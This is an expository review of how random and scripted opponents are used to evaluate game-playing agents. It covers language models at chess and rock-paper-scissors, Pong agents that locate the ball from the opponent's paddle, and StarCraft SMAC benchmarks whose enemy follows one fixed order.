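A score against random play is a useful minimum standard in games where random play loses. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), a mostly random bot won about 1% of its games against other bots, while a simple scripted attacker won 36%. An agent that couldn't beat the random bot would be incompetent. For chess, *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) treats random legal moves as the lower bound on performance, because making them requires knowing the rules but no skill.

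In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) screened 44 language models for a harder test by having each play 30 games against a random player. Only models trained to reason at length before answering scored above 50%, counting draws as half. The other models won 0.7% of their games on average, although the random player checkmated them in only 2.8%. Most of their games (71.9%) ended because the model failed to follow the instructions for choosing a move. The score against the random player therefore mainly measured whether a model could get through a game.

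Games against a random player stopped being informative for the highest-scoring models. OpenAI's o3 won every game at its medium reasoning setting, and at its low setting it won 90% and drew the rest. Kolasani and colleagues then played o3 at the low setting against a chess engine of adjustable strength. They estimated o3's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess skill, at 758, only slightly above the average for human players on a popular chess website.

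A random opponent can also show whether an agent's success depends on its opponents being predictable. The largest Chinchilla model scored 994 points out of 1,000 against RockBot and 979 against CopyBot, which plays the move that would have beaten its opponent's last one. It scored about zero against RandBot, so its gains came entirely from exploiting the other bots' predictable play. In a game where good moves should work against most opponents, a similar drop would suggest that the agent had learned a shortcut.

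In rock-paper-scissors, however, the skill lies in exploiting an opponent's habits. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) compared people and language models against 15 scripted bots over 300 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did against bots whose rules did not adapt, largely because they found the patterns sooner. A win earned 3 points and a loss deducted 1, so every player would have averaged two-thirds of a point per round against a random opponent, which would have hidden the difference.

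The random test also doesn't detect agents that fail to exploit an opponent's patterns. *Position* (2024), a paper on testing language models' understanding of other players, describes open-source models that faced an opponent who played rock in all 100 rounds. The models chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often, which kept them safe from exploitation but passed up nearly 100 easy points. Against a random opponent, they would have scored the same as the best pattern-finder.

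### How often random play finds an exact sequence

A random player beats an agent that always plays rock a third of the time, by playing paper, but loses equally often by playing scissors, so its wins and losses cancel out on average. Some weaknesses are harder to find because they appear only after a specific sequence of several moves, which random play may never produce.

Suppose an adversary has 6 possible actions and needs 10 exact moves to make the agent fail. There are 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 possible sequences, so the chance of success is 1 in 60,466,176 per attempt. In 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of finding the weakness at least once is

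1 − (1 − 1/60,466,176)^1000 ≈ 0.00002.

The tester would need about 42 million attempts for an even chance of success. It would need no fewer if the right move depended on how the agent had just responded, provided that only one of the six actions worked at each step.

The chance rises quickly if many sequences work. If m of them do, the 1 in the fraction becomes m.

| Sequences that work | Chance per attempt | Chance in 1,000 attempts |
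|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 60,466,176 | 0.00002 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 60,466 | 0.016 |
| 46,656 (only four of the ten moves matter) | 1 in 1,296 | 0.54 |
| 279,936 (only three of the ten moves matter) | 1 in 216 | 0.99 |

A thousand random games are thus a reasonable way to find weaknesses that many different sequences trigger, but they are very unlikely to find a weakness that needs one specific long sequence. Long games help somewhat because the sequence can begin at any point, and a game of 1,000 moves contains 991 overlapping ten-move sequences.

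A trained adversary can do much better if it gets feedback along the way. If each correct move visibly weakened the agent, and the adversary could replay the same game, it could find the moves one at a time in at most 60 attempts. If nothing happened until it had made all ten correct moves, it would have no partial success to learn from and might do little better than chance.

### A benchmark of 43 programs

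Billings barred the uniformly random player from his rock-paper-scissors competitions because it was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack". He called its play "optimal", since nobody can exploit it, but asked for "maximal" programs that take risks to exploit weaker opponents. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of a later online contest, random entries there also finish in the middle, winning about half their matches, while the top programs win 80% to 90%.

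Uniform play keeps its guarantee against strong opponents. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) tests a prompting method that helps language models follow specified probabilities. With this method, a model's average score stayed near zero against ten strong bots, even though the bots could see the full history of moves.

Lanctot and colleagues turned Billings's competitions into a benchmark for learning agents. Its 43 programs include simple ones that the organiser supplied, such as RockBot, and sophisticated entries written to predict their opponents. Iocaine Powder, for example, makes several predictions of the opponent's next move and allows for the possibility that the opponent is anticipating its reply. It uses whichever approach has worked best so far. Greenberg, which won the second competition, adds more predictors to this method.

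Lanctot and colleagues measured three things about the programs:

- **Head-to-head return.** Every program played every other for 1,000 matches of 1,000 rounds. A program's population return is its average score per match.
- **Exploitability.** They took the program's largest average loss to any of the 43. As a check, they also trained eight reinforcement-learning agents against each program and took the best result. The 43 programs found about 75% as much exploitability as these trained adversaries did, on average.
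- **Predictability.** They trained a neural network to predict each program's next move from the previous 20 rounds. It was right 100% of the time for RockBot and between 48% and 94% of the time for the competition entries.

The programs also shared some habits. A network trained on 30 of them correctly predicted 55.7% of the moves that held-out programs made when playing each other, well above the one-third expected by chance. An agent might therefore learn something from one set of opponents that helps against another.

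Lanctot and colleagues trained some agents only against separate learners of the same type, so these agents had not met any of the 43 programs before testing. They trained others directly against the programs. One of these, which used a method called IMPALA, reached a population return of 220 against the programs it trained on. When they trained it on 33 of the programs and tested it on the other 10, it averaged 120 to 130, so roughly half of its apparent skill had depended on having met the opponents before.

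Their strongest agent, PopRL, trained against a mixture of the 43 programs and another PopRL agent. Playing the programs trained it to exploit a variety of habits, while playing the other agent tested its play for weaknesses. The researchers ranked all the players by an aggregate score, population return minus the largest average loss to any program.

Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) report the newest results in *Code-Space Response Oracles*. They asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write programs that play rock-paper-scissors instead of choosing each move itself. In each of 20 stages, it wrote a program to beat a mixture of its earlier ones. The table combines their results with those of Lanctot and colleagues.

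| Player | Population return | Largest average loss | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.6 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla, largest model | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Best agent that never trained on the programs, apart from language models | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Gemma 3, largest model tested (2026) | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
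| Gemini-written programs, best method (2026) | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Uniform play | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| Neural networks trained in similar stages (2026) | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |

Uniform play has a true expected loss of zero, so its measured loss of 9.3 indicates the size of the measurement error. This error comes mainly from taking the worst of 43 noisy averages.

A Q-learning agent that remembered the last ten rounds had a largest loss of only 8.6, but its population return was −0.5. Lanctot and colleagues misprint its aggregate score as 8.1; Hennes and colleagues give the correct figure, −9.1. The agent had about 3.5 billion possible histories to learn about and at most a billion rounds of training, so it had probably learned too little to develop habits that an opponent could exploit.

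None of Lanctot and colleagues' agents outperformed Greenberg and Iocaine Powder while being harder to exploit. PopRL came closest, with a slightly higher population return than Iocaine Powder, but its largest loss was twice as big and it had trained on the programs used to test it.

Hennes and colleagues did not close the gap. Their best single program had a population return of 238.3, which would place it third by that measure. It uses 32 predictors and tries to work out how its opponent is predicting it, much as the top two programs do. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini may have learned about such strategies from its training data, so this isn't clean evidence that it discovered them by playing. When they gave Gemini no information about the opponents it had to beat, its programs still averaged 135 points a match across the 43 opponents, but lost an average of 614 points to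 whichever opponent exploited them most.

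## Atari Pong: agents that read the ball's position off the scripted opponent

Purves and colleagues argued that predictable adversaries give misleading results, but none of their experiments included one. Experiments with Pong provide good evidence for the claim. Exploiting an opponent's habits is part of the skill in rock-paper-scissors, but a Pong agent is supposed to learn to hit a ball. Many agents seem to have learned instead to copy an opponent that was following the ball.

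Pong is a simple version of table tennis. Each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen to return the ball. A player scores a point when the opponent misses, and the first to 21 wins. Researchers report the agent's points minus the opponent's, so scores run from −21 to 21. The game is part of the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games widely used as a benchmark in reinforcement learning. The agent usually sees only the pixels and controls the right paddle, while a built-in script controls the left.

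### How the opponent's paddle gives away the ball's height

The scripted opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, even when the ball is travelling away. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle for 100,000 frames while an agent played at random. The correlation between the two heights was 0.996. A correlation of 1 would mean that a straight-line formula could give the ball's height exactly from the paddle's.

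With a correlation of r, the typical error of such a formula is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the ball's height, or about 9% of that standard deviation here. If the ball were equally likely to be anywhere in the 156-pixel range of play, this error would be about 4 pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so the opponent's position indicates the ball's height accurately enough for the agent to play by it.

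An agent could therefore follow either of two rules:

- Move towards the height of the ball.
- Move towards the height of the opponent's paddle.

Against the built-in opponent, following the ball and following the opponent's paddle produce nearly the same actions and nearly the same score. Following the paddle is a shortcut. The opponent's script never changes, so the link between its paddle and the ball is as dependable as the way the ball bounces. The paddle may even be easier to use than the ball, since Delfosse and colleagues note that the ball flickers on the screen.

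### The kill shot and the half-random opponent

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues had already suspected that a Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent, though they proposed a different mechanism. Their agent beat the scripted opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. From watching the agent play, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top.

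Greydanus and colleagues then made saliency maps, which show how much each part of the image affects the agent's decision. They blurred small patches of the current frame in turn and measured how much the network's output changed. As the ball approached, blurring anything except the agent's own paddle, even the ball, made little difference. After the agent had played the kill shot, blurring the ball had the largest effect. They concluded that the agent was carrying out a precise series of actions that worked because the ball and the opponent moved deterministically.

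This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The agent remembered earlier frames, so it might already have predicted the ball's path, and blurring the latest frame would then have little effect. Greydanus and colleagues also did not test the agent against a different opponent.

Neuwirth and Riley (2021), in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, ran into the problem while building an exhibit where visitors could play Pong against an agent. They wrote their own version of the game with two scripted opponents. The "consistently-tracking" opponent always followed the ball, like the Atari one. The "partially-tracking" opponent followed the ball only when it was approaching, and moved up or down at random while the ball travelled towards the agent.

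Agents trained against the consistent tracker often reached 21 points after about 6,000 rounds of training. But against the partial tracker or a person, they did no better than an agent choosing actions at random. Neuwirth and Riley suggested that the agents had used the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position. Training against the partial tracker was not an easy fix, because an agent trained this way never scored more than 15 points in a game in 10,000 rounds.

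When Neuwirth and Riley increased the ball's diameter from 2 pixels to 6, the agent outperformed all their others and could compete with a person. This fits the idea that agents rely on the opponent's paddle when the ball is hard to see. But Neuwirth and Riley don't make clear which scripted opponent this agent trained against. The larger ball may have stopped the agent from learning an available shortcut, or it may just have made the game easier to learn when no shortcut was available.

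### Hiding the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues found more direct evidence by training agents whose decisions people can read. These agents list the objects on the screen, calculate relations between them, such as distances, and then choose an action using a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions). In Pong, one agent based its actions on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

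To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it play as usual. Their readable agents fell to about the level of random play, as did ordinary agents that learned from pixels. Saliency maps had not revealed the problem. For the pixel-based agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is consistent with sensible play. A map can show that the opponent's paddle matters to a decision, but not whether the agent is trying to hit the ball past it or using it to find the ball.

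Delfosse and colleagues then trained readable agents without any information about the opponent. These agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible. In ordinary Pong they scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the readable agents that could see the opponent, so the shortcut had brought no measurable benefit. The researchers also found that an agent rewarded for keeping its paddle level with the ball mastered the game without relying on the opponent.

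### The lazy enemy

Hiding the opponent's paddle removes a cue to the ball's position, but it also changes the image the agent sees. A cleaner test keeps the paddle visible but stops it from following the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of agent this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, using HackAtari, a set of more than 200 modifications to Atari games.

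In Blüml and colleagues' "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. The game's source code isn't public, so they changed its memory during play. One memory cell records the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever that value indicated that the ball was moving towards the agent, they overwrote the opponent's vertical position with its previous value.

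Suppose the opponent returns the ball at a height of 80 pixels and the ball reaches the agent's side at 130. The ordinary opponent follows the ball and ends up near 130, so an agent that copies its position is in the right place. The lazy enemy is still at 80, so an agent that copies its position misses the ball by 50 pixels, about three times the height of the agent's paddle.

All the agents had trained only on the original game. Blüml and colleagues tested each kind of agent for 30 episodes on each version of the game, ten with each of three random seeds. They reported the interquartile mean, the average after dropping the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. DQN is Q-learning with a deep neural network, and C51, i-DQN and MDQN are variants of it. PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

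| Player | Original Pong | Lazy enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 [17, 19] | −15 [−17, −12] |
| C51 | 5 [4, 6] | −13 [−15, −8] |
| PPO | 18 [14, 19] | −15 [−17, −13] |
| IMPALA | 9 [7, 11] | 6 [1, 10] |
| i-DQN | 19 [19, 20] | −18 [−19, −17] |
| MDQN | 20 [18, 20] | −16 [−18, −12] |
| People new to the study | −15.2 [−18, −10] | −12.2 [−17, −6] |
| Random play | −20.6 [−21, −20] | −20.6 [−21, −20] |

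Five of the six kinds of agent went from winning to losing heavily. They still did somewhat better than random play, perhaps because they made some use of the ball, or because a ball hit almost straight across arrives near the height of the stationary paddle, so they could still judge the ball's position from the paddle.

IMPALA lost only three points, and its two intervals overlap. Blüml and colleagues suggest several features of its training that might explain this, but they didn't test them separately. IMPALA also played the original game worse than most of the other agents, so its result does not show that avoiding the shortcut requires a better learning method.

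Giving agents simplified images of the game's objects instead of the full screen also helped. Two sets of PPO agents trained this way scored 18 and 19 in original Pong and 12 against the lazy enemy. As with Neuwirth and Riley's larger ball, a clearer view of the ball may have made the opponent's paddle less useful for locating it. But these agents also trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million, which may explain part of the difference.

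### Random repetition of the agent's actions

The tests included some randomness. At each step, the game had a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new one. Researchers call these "sticky actions" and use them to stop agents from succeeding by memorising a sequence. If an agent chooses ten actions in a row, each different from the one before, the chance that the game carries them all out as chosen is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Each game also began with a random delay of up to 30 steps.

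According to Blüml and colleagues, the agents had trained with sticky actions too, as the standard protocol requires. The researchers downloaded most of the agents already trained, but they trained the PPO agents themselves with sticky actions, and those agents lost 33 points against the lazy enemy.

The shortcut could survive because sticky actions disrupt only the agent's own movements. They make the ball's path less predictable, but the opponent still follows the ball, so its paddle remains a good guide to the ball's height even in games that no agent has seen before. Sticky actions can expose an agent that repeats a fixed routine, which is what Greydanus and colleagues suspected, but to catch one that copies the opponent's paddle, a tester has to stop the paddle's position from matching the ball's.

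### A paddle that moves at random

If the opponent moved up or down at random regardless of the ball, its height would be unrelated to the ball's position, so an agent that relied on it should miss many of the balls it used to return. Neuwirth and Riley's results support this prediction, because their partial tracker moved randomly just when the agent needed to locate the ball. However, that opponent was only partly random, and they used small networks and their own version of Pong.

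Researchers can now easily test Pong agents against a fully random opponent. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors in *JAXtari*, and their Pong modifications include a "random enemy" and a lazy one. They trained PPO agents on the original versions of 15 games and found that performance fell under most modifications. However, their main results combine many games and modifications, so the claim that a fully random paddle would expose the shortcut in standard Atari agents is still an inference.

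The final score might also be a poor measure in such a test. A random paddle misses many balls, so an agent that had lost its cue could still win points. Its score might fall less than the quality of its play, or even look respectable. Measuring the share of balls that the agent returns would avoid this problem, as would comparing its score with that of an agent trained against the random paddle. Neuwirth and Riley's partial tracker has an advantage here because it still defends properly when the ball comes towards it.

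### Whether any agent would have failed

One objection to all these tests is that a learned policy may fail whenever its surroundings change, whether or not it uses a shortcut. Blüml and colleagues reply that they chose changes that people find no harder, because a lower score in a harder game may simply reflect the difficulty. They argue that an agent was choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons if its score collapses when the game is no harder for people.

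In a human study of 15 games, including Pong, 128 people each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a modified version for 15. In Pong, the average score rose from −15.2 to −12.2 with the lazy enemy. The intervals around these averages are wide and overlap, so the rise is not good evidence that the change made the game easier, but nothing suggests that it made the game much harder.

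The human result is weaker evidence than the paper's title implies. The players were beginners who were already losing badly to the original opponent, so their scores could not fall much further, and they played the lazy enemy only after extra practice. Against the lazy enemy, the C51 agents lost their large advantage over these beginners and scored −13, about the same as the beginners did.

Blüml and colleagues' measure of change makes the contrast between people and IMPALA look larger. It divides the change in score by the difference between the original score and the score for random play. By this measure, people improved by 55% and IMPALA declined by 10%, although each score changed by about three points.

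An experiment with retrained agents better answers the objection about difficulty. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) found in *HackAtari* that PPO agents trained on original Pong scored 16.0 there and −12.6 against the lazy enemy, while those trained against the lazy enemy scored 18.1 against it. The modified game is therefore no harder for this type of agent to learn, and its picture contains enough information to play well.

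Even so, a collapse in score doesn't show what caused it, because agents that learn from pixels can fail for many reasons. In Blüml and colleagues' tests on Breakout, an Atari game with no opponent, colouring the paddle and ball red cut the PPO agents' score from 391 to 4. The explanation for Pong is convincing because the opponent's paddle moves with the ball, an interpretable agent compared the heights of the two paddles, and agents trained without seeing the opponent did not need it.

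### Opponents trained to beat the agent

The lazy enemy tests one suspected weakness. In *Does DQN really learn?*, He, Rammohan and colleagues (2022) trained new opponents to beat already trained agents, so that they could look for weaknesses without specifying them in advance. They first trained a standard DQN agent against the built-in opponent for 45 million steps. Like Greydanus and colleagues' agent, it learned a kill shot, aimed at the top or bottom of the screen.

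They also trained agents by two forms of self-play, in which the agent regularly changed sides:

- **Pool.** The agent played copies of itself picked at random from the five most recent. The program added a new copy every 250,000 steps.
- **Chainer.** Each agent played only its predecessor, starting with the standard DQN agent. Once it won by an average of more than 15 points over ten games, it became the opponent for the next agent in the chain.

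He and colleagues then froze each agent and trained an opponent against it. Opponents learned to beat the standard DQN agent by the full 21 points within about a million steps. Pool and Chainer agents from later in training were harder to beat than earlier ones, and opponents still scored less against them after six million steps. This is evidence that they resist deliberate attack better, though a stronger or longer-trained opponent might score more.

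The standard DQN agent also lost by wide margins to opponents that had not trained to beat it. A Pool agent with only half a million steps of training beat it by an average of 18.2 points, and one with 25 million steps beat it by 20.4. The first Chainer agent beat it by 16.7 points and the seventh by 20, but these results are weaker evidence because the first Chainer agent had trained specifically against the standard agent.

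He and colleagues also looked for information about the ball inside the networks. They fitted a linear formula that used the activity in each network's final layer to predict where the ball would land on the agent's side. The formula explained 41% of the variation for the standard agent, 55% for Pool and 57% for Chainer. The typical error fell modestly, from about 17 pixels to between 14 and 15 on a board 82 pixels high.

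Self-play might discourage the paddle shortcut in particular. If both players copied each other's paddles, neither would follow the ball, and a player that learned to watch it would gain an advantage. But He and colleagues did not hide or freeze the opponent's paddle, so their results don't show whether the Pool and Chainer agents had stopped relying on it.

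## StarCraft battles: winning against an enemy that follows one fixed order

The Pong agents faced an opponent that everyone knew was a simple script. In StarCraft, researchers tested teams of agents for several years against what they thought was the game's own AI on a "very difficult" setting. When another group removed the AI from the game, nothing changed, and they discovered that the enemy had been following one fixed order.

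StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, used only the fighting to create SMAC, a benchmark for teamwork. Each unit on one side is a separate agent that sees only its own surroundings. At each step it can move in one of four directions, stop, or attack an enemy within range. The agents share a reward for damage, kills and victories. They win by destroying every enemy before time runs out, and otherwise they lose.

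The benchmark has 14 battles, called maps, most of them named after the units involved. In 2s3z, each side has two stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three zealots, which fight at close range. In 5m_vs_6m, five marines face six. Winning the harder maps takes techniques that good human players use, such as concentrating fire on one enemy at a time and "kiting", in which a unit draws an enemy into a chase and shoots it while staying out of reach.

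Samvelyan and colleagues asked other researchers not to edit the maps or change the difficulty of the enemy AI. This made results comparable, but it also meant everyone trained and tested against the same opponent.

### An AI player that gave no orders

Some of the same researchers listed unpredictability among the benchmark's strengths in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020). They wrote that the enemy's behaviour "differs across individual runs" and that the delay before an agent can shoot again is partly random.

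Both papers set the AI to level 7, "very difficult", and then add that, "however", experiments suggest this setting does significantly affect how the enemy units fight. The "however" would make more sense if "does" were meant to be "does not", and a later test supports that reading.

Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) needed to reproduce SMAC's enemy for *SMAClite*, their lightweight copy of SMAC. The enemy's behaviour looked too simple for a difficult AI. On three maps, they had agents act at random against it at various difficulty levels, using the same random seed each time. The enemy units behaved identically, and the rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. The behaviour and rewards still didn't change when they removed the AI player altogether, leaving nobody in control of the enemy units.

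The units followed a script in the map file that gives them a single order at the start, to "attack-move" to a certain point, usually where the agents begin. A unit with this order moves towards the point, attacks anything it meets on the way and guards the point once it arrives. *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same order in the map files and adds that the units automatically attack nearby agents and keep switching targets.

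This doesn't show that Rashid and colleagues were wrong about differences between runs, because Michalski and colleagues kept the random seed constant. Both findings can be true because the enemy's actions can vary while its policy stays the same. The order never changes, but where a unit goes and whom it attacks depend on what it meets, and random delays between shots can alter that.

A simple enemy can still be hard to beat. Rashid and colleagues tried a hand-written program that sends the whole team to attack the nearest enemy. The program won 90% of battles on 2s3z and 81% on a similar map, but none on nine of the 14 maps. In most of those nine, the enemy has more units than the agents, so it can win without clever tactics.

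However, the enemy's fixed order has a weakness. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where the enemy has one extra zealot, Deng and colleagues found that many trained teams won by hiding. Some of the enemy units marched to the agents' starting point, found nobody there and got stuck, so the agents could attack them one at a time.

### Winning with only a clock

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents needed to observe the battle at all. They trained "open-loop" policies, whose only inputs are the number of steps that have passed and which team member the policy controls, with no information about the enemy, teammates or even their own unit's health.

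The idea can work because a fixed enemy is part of the agents' surroundings. Suppose that a battle always begins in state s₀ and that the team's actions at step t, written a_t, fully determine what happens next:

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).

The function f includes the enemy's response. The enemy may react to every move, but it reacts in the same way each time, so a winning team that always makes the same choice in the same state will produce the same battle every time. A second team could memorise the actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, and win without observing anything.

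SMAC has some randomness, so this argument doesn't guarantee that memorising will work there. Ellis and colleagues tested whether it would, using two standard methods. MAPPO is a team version of PPO, and QMIX is a team version of Q-learning that combines the agents' separate estimates of future reward into one for the team. During training, both methods could still use the full state of the battle to improve the policies, but the policies could not see it.

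With MAPPO, the open-loop policies did as well as ordinary ones on 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane. They also won often on 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, though ordinary policies did much better there. On 2c_vs_64zg, where two large machines face 64 small creatures, open-loop MAPPO learned nothing, while open-loop QMIX did well. Neither method produced a good open-loop policy on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z or 5m_vs_6m.

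These policies probably had slightly more information than the current timestep. SMAC tells each agent which actions are currently possible, and an attack is possible only if the target is in range. Ellis and colleagues removed this information for one separate challenge, so it was presumably still available here. An agent could then follow a rule such as "attack enemy three if possible, otherwise move east", which is more flexible than a memorised sequence but still ignores almost everything about the battle.

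Ellis and colleagues also examined QMIX's learned Q-values, which are its estimates of future reward. They trained a model to predict the Q-values using only the time elapsed in the battle. Its typical error peaked at about 15% of the average Q-value and was 5–10% for most of a battle, not much higher than the error of a model given all the information about the battle.

The Q-value result is weaker evidence than the win rates. The reward still to be earned tends to shrink as a battle goes on, so elapsed time alone should predict much of the Q-value. But an agent chooses by comparing the values of the actions available at one moment. Those values could easily differ by less than 5%, in which case a model could predict Q-values well and still lead to bad choices.

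The win rates show that a team can win on several maps without reacting to the enemy. Ordinary agents may still react, since they can see the battle and won more often on many maps. But a high score on 2s3z or 3s5z is no evidence that a team reacts to its enemy, because a team that doesn't could score just as well.

Open-loop policies can also fail on a map that isn't a good test of general skill. A memorised sequence wasn't enough on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, but Deng and colleagues saw teams on the same map hide and ambush the stuck zealots. Although those teams may well have been watching the enemy closely, they still depended on a flaw in its script.

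### New teams and starting positions

Ellis and colleagues' remedy, SMACv2, randomises each team's units and starting positions before every battle. In some battles the two sides start in mirrored positions, and in others the enemy surrounds the agents. Agents can no longer know in advance what kind of unit they will control or where they will start.

The changes in SMACv2 worked against memorising, as intended. The open-loop policy failed on every SMACv2 map, including those where ordinary MAPPO and QMIX policies won often. Time alone also predicted Q-values less well. Hiding everything else raised the prediction error by at most 7% of the average Q-value on the original maps, but by at least 12% on the SMACv2 maps tested.

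But according to Deng and colleagues, the map still determines how the enemy behaves in SMACv2, as in the original. Agents now have to observe the enemy's position and units, but they can still rely on those units to act the same way on a given map.

### Mixing the enemy's scripts

SMAC-HARD, Deng and colleagues' benchmark, changes the enemy's behaviour instead. To show why this matters, they first wrote three enemies for 10m_vs_11m, a battle of ten marines against eleven. One enemy shoots at the nearest marine, one shoots at the weakest, and one picks between these two strategies at random. After 2 million training steps, QMIX and MAPPO won all or nearly all of their battles against either strategy alone. Against the random mixture, QMIX won 36.9% and MAPPO 39.4%.

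Recordings of the battles suggest a reason. If the enemy shoots at the nearest marine, a wounded marine should step back. If the enemy shoots at the weakest, the wounded marine should step forward to draw fire while the others attack. A team facing the mixture therefore has to work out which strategy the enemy is using before deciding whether to move its wounded forward or back.

For the full benchmark, Deng and colleagues used language models to plan strategies for both sides, write them as scripts and suggest improvements after simulated battles. SMAC-HARD then picks an enemy script at random, with equal probabilities unless the user changes them.

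Deng and colleagues trained some agents against these mixed scripts and others only against the default enemy. They then tested the second group against the mixed scripts without further training (a "black-box" test). The table shows their reported win rates, averaged over 23 maps.

| Trained against | Tested against | Training steps | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default enemy | Default enemy | 2 million | 78% | 76% |
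| Mixed scripts | Mixed scripts | 2 million | 38% | 42% |
| Mixed scripts | Mixed scripts | 10 million | 58% | 57% |
| Default enemy | Mixed scripts | 10 million | 12% | 11% |

Most of the gap between the last two rows must come from what the agents had learned to expect. The mixed scripts are clearly harder to learn against than the default enemy, but that can't explain the gap, because both groups trained for equally long and faced the same test. Deng and colleagues ran the black-box test with four training methods in all, and on 12 of the 23 maps none of them produced a win.

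The zero win rate in the black-box test on 2m_vs_1z may reflect only the difficulty of SMAC-HARD's version of the map, rather than overfitting, because all five methods trained against that version also won no games. On this map, two marines face one zealot. The default zealot turns on whichever marine is attacking it, so the marines can take turns shooting and keep it running back and forth. In SMAC-HARD, the zealot sticks to one marine, which has to keep running while the other shoots.

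Results were more encouraging on the maps with three stalkers against zealots. With three of the four methods, agents trained against the default enemy did better in the black-box test against five zealots than against three. QMIX rose from 34% to 53%, MAPPO from 41% to 54%, and QPLEX, another team version of Q-learning, from 36% to 86%. The fourth method, HAPPO, fell from 37% to zero.

Deng and colleagues suggest that agents can beat three zealots by attacking aggressively but must learn kiting to beat five. Kiting is a good response to zealots in general, so it still works when their script changes.

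They take this as support for training against diverse strategies, but these agents had trained against only one. On the five-zealot map, QMIX and QPLEX did better against the mixed scripts after training on the default enemy (53% and 86%) than after training on the mixed scripts (34% and 50%). Agents can apparently learn a general skill from a scripted enemy if the battle is hard enough to rule out easier ways of winning.

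Researchers still use the older versions alongside the new one. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses SMAC and SMACv2, while *MARPO* (2025) uses SMAC and SMAC-HARD. Only the SMAC-HARD results involve an enemy whose strategy varies.

### Sixty-three enemy scripts

Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, varied the enemy more systematically. They used SMAX, a simulator of SMAC-style battles that runs on graphics processors and makes the enemy's script easy to change. Their study altered five things about the enemy:

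- whether it shoots at all
- whether it shoots at the closest agent, the weakest or a random one
- whether it keeps to the same target
- whether it moves towards the centre, towards the agents or at random
- whether it goes after the closest agent, the weakest or a random one

An enemy that shoots can combine these settings in 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 ways. If it doesn't shoot, only the last two settings matter, which adds 3 × 3 = 9 more. Kim and colleagues combined these 63 scripts with three starting distances, which gives 189 configurations. The program picks one configuration before each battle and keeps it until the end.

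MAPPO and QMIX won nearly every battle against the default SMAX enemy but did far worse when the enemy's strategy changed. Training against several enemies gave limited help. In Kim and colleagues' opening demonstration, both methods won about 60% of battles against the strategies they had trained on and about 20% against new ones.

Kim and colleagues' main experiments used three sizes of training set on five maps. In each table cell, the first figure is the win rate against configurations from training, and the second is the win rate against new ones. LEICA is their proposed training method.

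| Configurations in training / test | MAPPO | QMIX | LEICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 3 | 76%, 67% | 64%, 62% | 95%, 89% |
| 10 / 5 | 54%, 20% | 58%, 17% | 76%, 55% |
| 30 / 10 | 54%, 17% | 52%, 23% | 64%, 34% |
| Average | 61%, 35% | 58%, 34% | 78%, 60% |

Across the rows, agents seem to cope worse with new enemies after training against more enemies, but the test also changed from row to row. In the smallest experiment, every battle began at the middle distance, and one of the three "new" enemies differed from a training enemy only in which agent it attacked. In the largest, six of the 10 test configurations began at the closest distance, compared with eight of the 30 training configurations.

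The training enemies were also easier in one respect. Five of the 30 in the largest experiment never shoot, while all ten test enemies do. Suppose that MAPPO won every battle against those five. Its win rate against the other 25 would then be

(30 × 53.5% − 5 × 100%) / 25 ≈ 44%.

This is still far above the 17% it managed against new enemies, so the harmless enemies explain at most 9 points of the 36-point gap. The closer starts may explain some of the rest. Training agents directly on the test configurations would show how much, as training on mixed scripts did for SMAC-HARD.

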